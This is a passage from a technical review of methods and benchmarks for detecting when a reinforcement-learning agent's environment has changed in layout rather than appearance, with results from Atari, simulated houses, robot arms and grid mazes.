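| Game and change | Kind | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid: new colours | Appearance | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Boxing: new colours for both boxers | Appearance | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | Structure | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
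| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | Structure | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 |
| River Raid: straight river | Structure | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |
| Bank Heist: cities in random order | Structure | 1,177 → 1,165 | 876 → 861 | 1,330 → 1,325 |

The masks protected well against new colours but much less against changes in how the game works. They did help in Pong, where the agent with object masks dropped only from 21 to 20 points when the opponent stopped moving, while the agent with ordinary pixels dropped from 21 to −4.

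River Raid shows how removing the background can hurt agents when the layout changes. The player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks, but the masks remove the river from the image. The agents still did well in training, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that they learned the river's course by playing. When the river became a straight channel of constant width, the masked agents' scores fell by almost two thirds. A DQN agent that saw ordinary pixels improved from 8,987 to 13,066 after the same change, so the straight river was not harder in itself.

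If a detector receives the same masked images as the agent, new riverbanks cannot appear in any single image. The only evidence of the change is what happens when the jet flies into them, so the detector would have to compare predicted and observed transitions. An input that leaves out appearance helps prevent false alarms, but only if it keeps the parts of the image that define the layout.

In the Bank Heist experiment, the agents still succeeded after the environment changed. The player drives through maze-like cities, which the game normally presents in a fixed order. Randomizing the order hardly affected the scores, perhaps because the agents already knew many of the cities.

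The size of the loss also depends on training. Blüml and colleagues moved the Space Invaders shields by the same three pixels, and their DQN agent, trained for 40 million frames, dropped only from 1,035 to 843, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The DQN agent that lost 91 per cent had trained for 200 million frames and scored about four times as high before the change. The two evaluations differ in other ways, but neither agent's result would reliably predict the other's.

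### Why the size of an image change does not measure harm

A detector might try to estimate harm from how much the image has changed. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* tests this idea in simulated houses, where agents must use camera images to find an object such as a bed or a fridge. An episode succeeds if the object is visible and within 1.5 metres.

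Each agent trained in one house. The researchers then changed the house's appearance, one feature at a time, and tested the agent from the same 25 starting positions. They checked in the simulator that the agent could reach exactly the same places before and after each change, so the layout was constant.

To measure the size of a change, they compared colour histograms with the Wasserstein distance. For one colour channel with brightness levels from 0 to 255, it is

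*W* = Σᵢ |*F*(*i*) − *G*(*i*)|

where *F*(*i*) and *G*(*i*) are the shares of pixels at or below level *i* before and after the change. If every pixel becomes five levels brighter, the distance is five gray levels.

Replacing the goal object with another of the same type shifted the colours by only about one gray level, but it reduced a PPO agent's success rate from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted the colours by about five levels, and the success rate was 0.95. A new sky shifted them by about as much as the lighting did, and the success rate fell to 0.75.

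In one house, new materials on the walls, floors and ceilings shifted the colour distributions by 58 to 81 gray levels and lowered PPO's success rate by 14 percentage points. A new goal object barely shifted the colour distributions but lowered the success rate by 41 points.

These are changes in appearance. Replacement objects also had different shapes, which changed the shortest distance to their surfaces by up to 0.49 metres, but this does not explain the failures. In the house where that distance changed most, PPO's success rate fell from 94 to 33 per cent, while the world-model agent TD-MPC2 still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The PPO agent had probably learned to recognise one specific fridge.

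Across all the changes, the size of the colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average loss of success. Most of this correlation arose because new surface materials caused larger colour shifts and larger losses than other changes did. The correlation was 0.11 among changes of surface material and 0.37 among the other changes. The average difference between matching pixels had a higher overall correlation, 0.86, because it retains some information about where the image changed.

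How much the changes hurt performance also depended on the agent and the house. When the researchers changed all the features together, the PPO agents succeeded 29 per cent of the time on average, while TD-MPC2 agents that used features from the pretrained network DINOv2 succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The PPO agents' success rate was 79 per cent in one house and 4 per cent in another.

The measured effects of single changes do not add up to the effect of the combination. For PPO, the separate losses sum to 0.94, but the loss under the combined changes was 0.64. For TD-MPC2 without DINOv2, the separate losses sum to 0.34, but the combined loss was 0.45. A failure detector that assigned a fixed penalty to each recognised change would overestimate the harm to PPO and underestimate the harm to this version of TD-MPC2.

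These tests show that the size of an image change is not a general measure of harm, but none of them involved a new layout, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm a moved doorway would do. A histogram is especially unsuitable for estimating this because it is identical for the two four-room plans.

### Uncertainty about the next action

Some detectors read the policy itself. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

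*H* = −Σ π(*a* | *o*) ln π(*a* | *o*)

where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of action *a* after observation *o*. With three actions, entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always chooses the same one, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11.

PEOC, which detects unfamiliar situations, uses this entropy as its score. It needs no extra network and was tested on procedurally generated levels. Such levels can differ in scenery and objects as well as layout, so telling them apart would not show that entropy responds to the layout.

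The idea works if unfamiliar images make the policy less certain. But in the four-room maze, the plain wall in B looks familiar. If the agent has no memory and has learned to turn left whenever it faces a wall, it will turn left with high probability here too, so entropy will stay low. An agent with memory might become less certain because it has never seen a wall at this point on its route, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

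High entropy can also be harmless. If two routes to the goal are equally long, a policy that chooses between them at random has high entropy at the junction. Some training methods reward entropy to encourage exploration, so an entropy threshold chosen for one agent may not suit another.

Goal misgeneralization is probably the worst case for detecting failure from policy entropy. An agent that runs past the coin may have low entropy throughout the episode because it is doing what worked in training.

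### Actions that do not settle

In *Generative Control as Optimization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present GeCO, a method that generates actions for robot arms that learn by imitation and also provides a detector score. Many imitation-learning policies produce a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in a fixed number of steps. GeCO instead continues until the adjustments become small or it reaches a limit.

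During training, GeCO mixes a demonstrated action sequence *a* with random noise *ε*:

*x* = *γa* + (1 − *γ*)*ε*

with *γ* chosen at random between 0 and 1. A network *f* receives *x* and the current observation *s*, and learns to output *c*(*γ*)(*ε* − *a*). The factor *c*(*γ*) falls to zero as *γ* approaches 1, so the output should vanish at the demonstrated actions. In use, each step subtracts a small multiple of the output:

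*x* ← *x* − *ηf*(*x*, *s*)

The score is the length of the output vector, ‖*f*(*x*, *s*)‖, at the last step. It should be close to zero in a familiar scene. In an unfamiliar scene, it may stay high because no nearby sequence makes the output zero.

The number of steps is a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar scene, because GeCO also needed more steps during difficult parts of familiar tasks, such as lining up the gripper with an object, than while the arm moved through empty space.

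Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten table-top tasks with the same objects in the same arrangement. They then tested whether the detector could tell 500 LIBERO-Goal episodes from 500 episodes of LIBERO-Spatial, which has similar objects in new arrangements. GeCO's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.53 for a baseline that used the training loss of an ordinary policy.

At the chosen threshold, the better of two alarm rules flagged 84 per cent of cases from the new scenes and 10 per cent of those from the familiar ones. Stopping at the first alarm cut the robot's time in the new scenes by 44 per cent. But GeCO plans many times in an episode. If the 10 per cent false alarm rate applies to each plan and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65 per cent after ten plans.

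This is one of the few tests of an agent's internal signals in which the positions of objects changed. The tasks and their written instructions also changed, so the test does not isolate the effect of layout. Because the policy takes the instruction as input, unfamiliar wording might raise the score even if every object stayed in place.

The baseline was also weaker than the method it was based on. The original method averages the loss over many random samples, for example 512, but Zhang and colleagues computed the loss only once per plan to save time.

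Although GeCO reads the policy, this test measured how well it detects change. The test labelled cases by the set of tasks they came from, not by whether the robot succeeded. An alarm in a rearranged scene would therefore count as correct even if the robot completed the task.

### Jacobian centroids

In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) test failure prediction directly. They measure how strongly parts of a world model respond to their inputs, as well as what those parts output.

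Let *g* be one block of a neural network and *x* its input. The Jacobian *J* is a table of derivatives, in which the entry *J*ᵢⱼ gives the rate at which output *i* changes with input *j*. The centroid adds up each column:

*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ ∂*g*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ, or *c* = *J*ᵀ**1**

where **1** is a vector of ones. Each entry of *c* is therefore the rate at which the sum of all outputs changes with one input.

For example, suppose a block has two outputs, max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂). At the input (2, 1), the outputs are 1 and 4. Both respond to small changes in the input, so the centroid is the sum of their coefficients, (1 + 1, −1 + 2) = (2, 1). Doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the outputs but leaves the centroid the same. At (1, 2), the first output is 0 and no longer responds to small changes, so the centroid becomes (1, 2). The centroid depends on which parts of the block are active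 and how they respond to the input, not simply on how large their outputs are.

The world model in these tests is a joint-embedding model, in which an encoder turns images into codes and a predictor estimates the next code. A planner compares many action sequences and selects one whose predicted final code is close to the goal image's code.

One centroid score compares the predictor's response to the next code it forecast with its response to the code the encoder computed after the action. The score is the cosine similarity of the two centroids, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A low score suggests that the model responds differently than it would have if its forecast had been right.

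TwoRoom is a simulated navigation task with two connected rooms. The agent succeeded in 84.4 per cent of episodes when goals were 25 steps away and in 34.8 per cent when they were 75 steps away. The table shows how well several scores separate failed from successful episodes at each distance, measured by AUROC.

| Score in TwoRoom | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids of predicted and actual codes | 0.910 | 0.913 |
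| Same comparison with the block's outputs | 0.756 | 0.817 |
| Planner's ordinary cost | 0.971 | 0.945 |
| Sparse goal features from centroids | 0.923 | 0.978 |
| Sparse goal features from outputs | 0.911 | 0.973 |
| Reconstruction error of centroids | 0.708 | 0.791 |

Sparse features describe a long vector of internal signals as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Here the dictionary had 256 patterns, and each description used four. The goal scores compare these descriptions, while the reconstruction error measures how badly the selected patterns reproduce the original vector.

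Centroids clearly improve the comparison between predicted and actual codes, but their overall advantage is much smaller. The planner's ordinary cost, which measures distance from the goal's code, gave the best result for near goals. For distant goals, sparse features from centroids scored only 0.005 higher than those from outputs, well within the variation between runs. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the comparison score did about equally well with centroids and outputs at both goal distances.

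Walker and colleagues also describe a check that runs at the first planning step, before the agent moves. It flags cases in which the encoder represents the goal as expected but the predictor does not respond accordingly. They set the threshold using only near goals, for which the check raised false alarms in 1 per cent of TwoRoom episodes.

With distant goals, the check flagged 125 of 250 episodes. The agent had succeeded in 3.8 per cent of those and about two thirds of the others. When the researchers gave the agent a goal 50 steps away in the flagged episodes, it reached that goal in 29.6 per cent of them. This raised the success rate over all episodes to 48.0 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent when they gave closer goals in the same number of randomly chosen episodes. Reaching a closer goal does not complete the original task, but the comparison shows that the check was better than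 chance at selecting episodes where a closer goal would help.

These tests moved the goal farther away but kept the same rooms and the same opening between them, so they give no evidence that centroids respond to a new layout. A distant goal is also visible to the planner from the start, which makes an early warning possible.

There may be no such warning when a doorway moves. Entropy, action scores and centroids all depend on what the agent has observed, so the limit on passive detection also applies to them.

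### Choosing what to detect

A failure detector is more useful than a change detector if someone must decide whether to stop a robot. With a failure detector, a robot that handles new layouts well would not have to stop whenever someone moved a table. The detector would also catch failures that no change detector should report, such as the 15.6 per cent of near-goal episodes in TwoRoom that ended in failure.

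Failures are harder to label than environment changes. A researcher who moves a doorway knows which episodes have changed, but labeling failures requires running the agent and deciding what counts as success. Failure labels can also go out of date, because further training can make the agent succeed in the changed maze even though the maze still differs from the one it first learned.

The most serious problem for failure detectors that read internal signals is an agent that confidently does the wrong thing. In the CoinRun experiments, an independent check for whether the coin had moved would have given a useful warning even if all the agent's internal signals looked normal. A change detector can also reveal opportunities that a failure detector would miss. When lava becomes safe in Balloch's grid world, a shorter route opens, but an agent on the old route still succeeds, so a failure detector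 would not flag the change.

An operator can combine the two by estimating how often a particular agent fails after a particular kind of change. Suppose a failure wastes ten minutes, and a check that would prevent it takes three. Checking saves time on average only if the probability of failure is above 30 per cent. In the first example in this section, the agent failed in 20 per cent of the changed mazes, so stopping at every correct alarm would lose time on average. If the same agent failed in 90 per cent of them, each stop would save an average of six minutes.

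## How to test whether a detector sees structure

If a detector gives higher scores in a new building than in the one where the agent trained, either the new layout or the new appearance could be the reason. A test of structure detection has to vary the two separately.

### Four test conditions

In the four-room maze, this takes four versions of the environment:

| | Training layout | Changed layout |
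|---|---|---|
| **Training wallpaper** | Unchanged maze | Moved doorway |
| **New wallpaper** | New wallpaper only | Both changes |

An ideal appearance detector responds only to the wallpaper, and an ideal structure detector only to the doorway. A novelty detector responds to anything unfamiliar. If the agent encounters the moved doorway in every episode, their AUROCs should be:

| Comparison | Appearance detector | Structure detector | Novelty detector |
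|---|---|---|---|
| New wallpaper against unchanged maze | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moved doorway against unchanged maze | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both changes against new wallpaper only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

A test that compares only the moved doorway with the unchanged maze can't distinguish a structure detector from a novelty detector. The last row gives a range for the novelty detector because new wallpaper alone may already bring its score to the maximum, in which case moving the doorway can't raise it further.

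Comparing the moved doorway directly with the new wallpaper may not distinguish a structure detector from a novelty detector. A structure detector would have an AUROC of 1 and an appearance detector 0, but a novelty detector's AUROC would depend on the size of each change. If the colour change were barely visible and the maze very different, the novelty detector would also score close to 1. The test therefore needs several strengths of appearance change, including some that alter nearly every pixel.

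### Matched patches and held-out mazes

Moving the doorway should leave local appearance the same, as it does in the four-room plan for small enough patches. Camera images are harder to check by hand, so a researcher can run a colour-histogram detector on images from matching viewpoints in both layouts. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is much higher, the layouts also differ in colour, and a good result from another detector is weak evidence that it responds to structure.

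Running the two-statistic detector of Aljaafari and colleagues on the same test would be another useful check. If it does as well as an elaborate detector, the test probably doesn't require a model of the layout.

For agents that train on many mazes, the unchanged condition should include mazes generated in the same way but held out of training. A detector that raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the training mazes but 60 per cent of the held-out mazes has memorised particular mazes, and a test that used only training mazes as the unchanged condition would miss this. The changed mazes must be ones the generator could not produce, such as mazes with two solid inner walls instead of one.

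### The same policy can behave differently

All four conditions should use the same policy, without further training. But new wallpaper can still change how the policy acts, which complicates the comparison.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, study this effect in a simple platform game. Their benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. Each pair differs in one aspect of how the game looks, while its physics and rewards stay the same. They prove that, for a policy that uses only the current image, new rendering has the same effect on the agent's path as a new policy would. With *v* for the appearance settings, the probability of action *a* in state *s* is

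π_v(*a* | *s*) = Σ π(*a* | *o*) *p*_v(*o* | *s*)

where the sum is over all images *o* that the state can produce. Suppose a policy jumps with probability 0.9 when it sees a cliff edge against a black background, but only 0.2 against a purple one. The cliff is the same, but the agent now usually walks off it.

The table gives success rates for agents trained with PPO, averaged over the pairs in each group. Cherepanov and colleagues used each run's best result at any point in training.

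| What changed in the image | Training conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Colour of the level | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Distracting characters and shapes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Agent's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 |

In the benchmark by Cherepanov and colleagues, the "layout" test only changes the level's colour from cyan to red. The benchmark therefore covers appearance changes and has no rearranged level. It also measures how well policies perform and does not test detectors.

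New backgrounds reduced the distance agents travelled by about 30 per cent on average. A detector that received only the agent's position might therefore detect a new background. In the four-condition test, it would look like an appearance detector even though it received no image.

Replaying recorded actions avoids this. In a simulator without randomness, the same actions in the same layout lead to the same positions, so only the images differ. After a doorway moves, the positions match until the agent reaches an altered wall. A second test with the agent in control is still necessary because the detector would run that way in practice.

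The benchmark's results also suggest a way to tell structure detectors from failure detectors. Rotating all hues by 180 degrees reduced the success rate by 99 per cent, while adding characters drawn from 27 designs did not affect it. A structure detector should ignore both changes, but a failure detector should respond to the new hues. The appearance condition should therefore include both changes that lower the success rate and changes that do not.

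### Comparing whole episodes

A detector's score may rise during an episode even if nothing has changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured this effect in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. In unchanged episodes, the researchers labelled everything after step 166 as changed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.812 on these false labels.

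To correct for this, they compared each score after a real change with the score at the same step of an unchanged episode with the same random seed. That detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of change fell from 0.901 to 0.539. The average for PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

An earlier benchmark is vulnerable to the same error. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) introduced each change at a random moment in an episode and compared the scores before and after it. The changed steps always come after the unchanged ones, so any score that rises with time has an advantage.

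Steps within an episode are also correlated, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent steps. Mittag and colleagues ran 20 changed episodes of each kind, with 334 steps after the change in each episode, for a total of 6,680 steps per kind. If two scores from the same episode have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average score is 1 + 333 × 0.2 = 67.6 times what it would be for independent steps. The 6,680 steps then provide as much evidence as about 99 independent steps, and a confidence interval that ignores the correlation is about eight times too narrow.

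Mittag and colleagues avoid this with an episode bootstrap. They draw whole episodes at random, with replacement, and recompute the AUROC from them. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval.

A test of structure needs many episodes because it has to show that the detector does not respond to changes in appearance alone, such as new wallpaper. With one score per episode and 20 episodes in each condition, an AUROC of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.68. With 200 episodes in each condition, the interval is roughly 0.44 to 0.56.

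A claim about changed layouts in general also requires testing many changed layouts. If all 200 changed episodes take place in one maze, the interval applies only to that maze. With many layouts, the bootstrap should resample layouts as well as episodes.

### Which conditions existing benchmarks cover

None of the following benchmarks and experiments has all four conditions or includes a changed layout.

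| Source | Input | Appearance or sensor changes | Structural changes | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Images in one game, state values in two tasks | Noise, blur and coarse pixels | Physics | No |
| Danesh and Fern | State values | Faulty sensors | Wind, gravity, body parts | No |
| Mittag and colleagues | State values | Faulty or delayed sensors | Faulty engine, altered movement | No |
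| Cherepanov and colleagues | Images | 34 pairs | None | No |
| *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* | Images | None | Physics and motors | No |

The choice of changes in the 2021 benchmarks also affects their results. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first looked for altered environments in which the trained agent failed, then tested detectors on those, so it is hard to tell whether a detector responded to the change or to the failure. Danesh and Fern left out changes that made the agent fail almost at once, because a crash is trivial to detect. A structure test should include changed mazes where the agent still succeeds and unchanged mazes where it gets stuck. Otherwise, a program that raises an alarm whenever the agent stops moving could do well.

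The main figures Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report are the best of several trials. One of their detectors randomly removes connections in the agent's network and measures how much the output varies. When they increased gravity in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the detector's best AUROC was 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and the lowest was 0.693.

The benchmark of Mittag and colleagues is the most thorough of these on detection. It compares eight detectors on nine kinds of change, using eight numbers that describe a spacecraft's position, speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Five of the changes alter the readings after they have been recorded. The other four alter the game while it is running, so the agent's reactions affect what happens next. A moved doorway would need to be tested in this second way.

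The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each change. A missed change counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
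| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Larger movements only with the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Movements that grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC over all nine changes, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of unchanged data, and few later scores exceeded it. The time-series detector, which summarises recent readings much as DEXTER does, had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps.

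The strength of a change had a large effect on how well it was detected. PEDM's AUROC for larger movements rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. The high scores for noisy readings therefore do not prove that sensor faults are generally easier to detect than altered movement.

The main-engine change is the most similar to a moved doorway, because it alters the result of only one action. It was also the hardest to detect, and PEDM never raised an alarm. But the low AUROC is partly due to how the benchmark counts steps. If a detector gave a fraction *q* of the steps after the change higher scores than every unchanged step, and performed at chance on the rest, its AUROC would be (1 + *q*)/2. Perfect detection on 27 per cent of the steps after the change would therefore give about 0.636.

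A layout test should give each episode one score, such as the highest score among its steps, and report separately how often the agent met the change. An agent might spend only 1 per cent of its steps at an altered doorway, in which case even perfect detection there would give a per-step AUROC of 0.505.

Researchers could build all four conditions with existing software. NovGrid can change the grid layout between episodes, and a second set of wall colours would provide the appearance changes.

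### Is detection the easy part?

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* concludes that an agent controlled from pixels can recognise a change much more easily than it can correct its actions. It bases the claim about detection on tests of its feature-based detector on a simulated walker and a simulated running body with heavier torsos. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught over 95 per cent of cases at each of the five torso weights tested, which ranged from three to eight times normal. Three of those weights were not used in setting up the detector.

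The results for other changes were mixed. A simpler rule in the same paper assigns each moment to the nearest known condition, either normal or one of two heavier torsos. The table shows how often it assigned a moment to a heavier torso when the walker met changes the rule had not been set up for.

| Change to the walker | Agent's average score | Flagged as changed |
|---|---|---|
| Torso twice as heavy | 40 | 70.2% |
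| Weaker motors | 63 | 54.3% |
| Lower friction | 935 | 1.1% |
| Twice the joint damping | 976 | 0.4% |

The rule often flagged the changes that ruined the agent's walk and almost never flagged those that hardly affected it. The features may therefore respond to a body that is falling or lying on the ground rather than to the altered physics. The experiments also did not include a walker that looked different but moved normally, so they cannot rule out that the rule only detects novelty.

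For layouts, detecting a change may be harder than adapting to it, the reverse of the order in the title. In the four-room maze, the agent has to reach an altered doorway to detect the change. Once it has found both changes, adapting is simple if it has a map, because A–C–D is the only route left. An agent using the clone-structured graphs described earlier could plan a new route as soon as an obstacle blocked the old one. An agent without a map might find both detecting and adapting hard.

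### A guarantee against false alarms

Most of these tests estimate a false-alarm rate from a limited number of episodes. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, describe a method that limits the rate in advance, for any kind of input. It works on whole episodes:

1. The method sets aside some training episodes and trains a classifier on the others to tell earlier episodes from later ones.
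2. After each new episode, it pairs that episode with one it set aside, shuffles the two and asks the classifier which is more recent.
3. It updates a running score according to whether the answer was right.
4. It adds the new episode to the classifier's training data and repeats the process.

If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so it is right half the time however good it is. After *n* episodes with *S* right answers, the running score is

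*M* = *e*^(*tS*) / ((1 + *e*^*t*)/2)^*n*

Luo and colleagues set *t* to 1. Each right answer then multiplies *M* by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These average 1, so *M* has no tendency to rise if the classifier is guessing. By Doob's inequality, the chance of *M* ever reaching a threshold *C* is then at most 1/*C*. With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the run lasts.

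The guarantee assumes that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. An agent that is still learning breaks this assumption because its later episodes differ from its earlier ones, and a camera that slowly gets dirty breaks it too. The alarm is then correct that something has changed, but the change may not be in the layout. By the four-condition test, recency prediction on camera images is a novelty detector. Giving the classifier a summary of which moves succeeded, instead of the images, might make it respond mainly to structure.

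The exchangeability assumption holds for held-out mazes if every episode has a newly generated maze, because the next maze is then the same kind as the earlier ones. If the agent trained repeatedly in the same ten mazes, an eleventh would break the assumption.

The calculation also assumes that each answer has an even chance of being right, regardless of the earlier answers. This can fail if the method reuses old episodes. Suppose it had set aside only one old episode, and the classifier ranked episodes by a fixed score. That episode would have a 1 in 14 chance (about 7 per cent, instead of 1 per cent) of ranking below all of the next 13, which would give 13 right answers in a row and a false alarm. Using each old episode only once avoids the problem.

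The method is also slow: even with a perfect classifier, it needs 13 episodes to reach the threshold of 100. Luo and colleagues intend it for gradual changes over many episodes, such as fading light or ageing sensors on aircraft that taxi along the same runways, not for stopping a robot in the middle of a task. They tested it on camera images from a flight simulator and on a free-floating robot, and it raised an alarm up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method.

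The method has no matching guarantee of detecting a change. With *t* = 1, *M* tends to grow only if the classifier is right more than 62 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, the agent sees a new doorway in 5 per cent of episodes. The classifier can recognise those episodes but has to guess in the rest, so it is right at most 52.5 per cent of the time, and *M* tends to shrink. Even with the best value of *t* for this case, about 0.1, a typical run would take around 3,700 episodes to reach the threshold, and the agent would probably see the doorway long before then.
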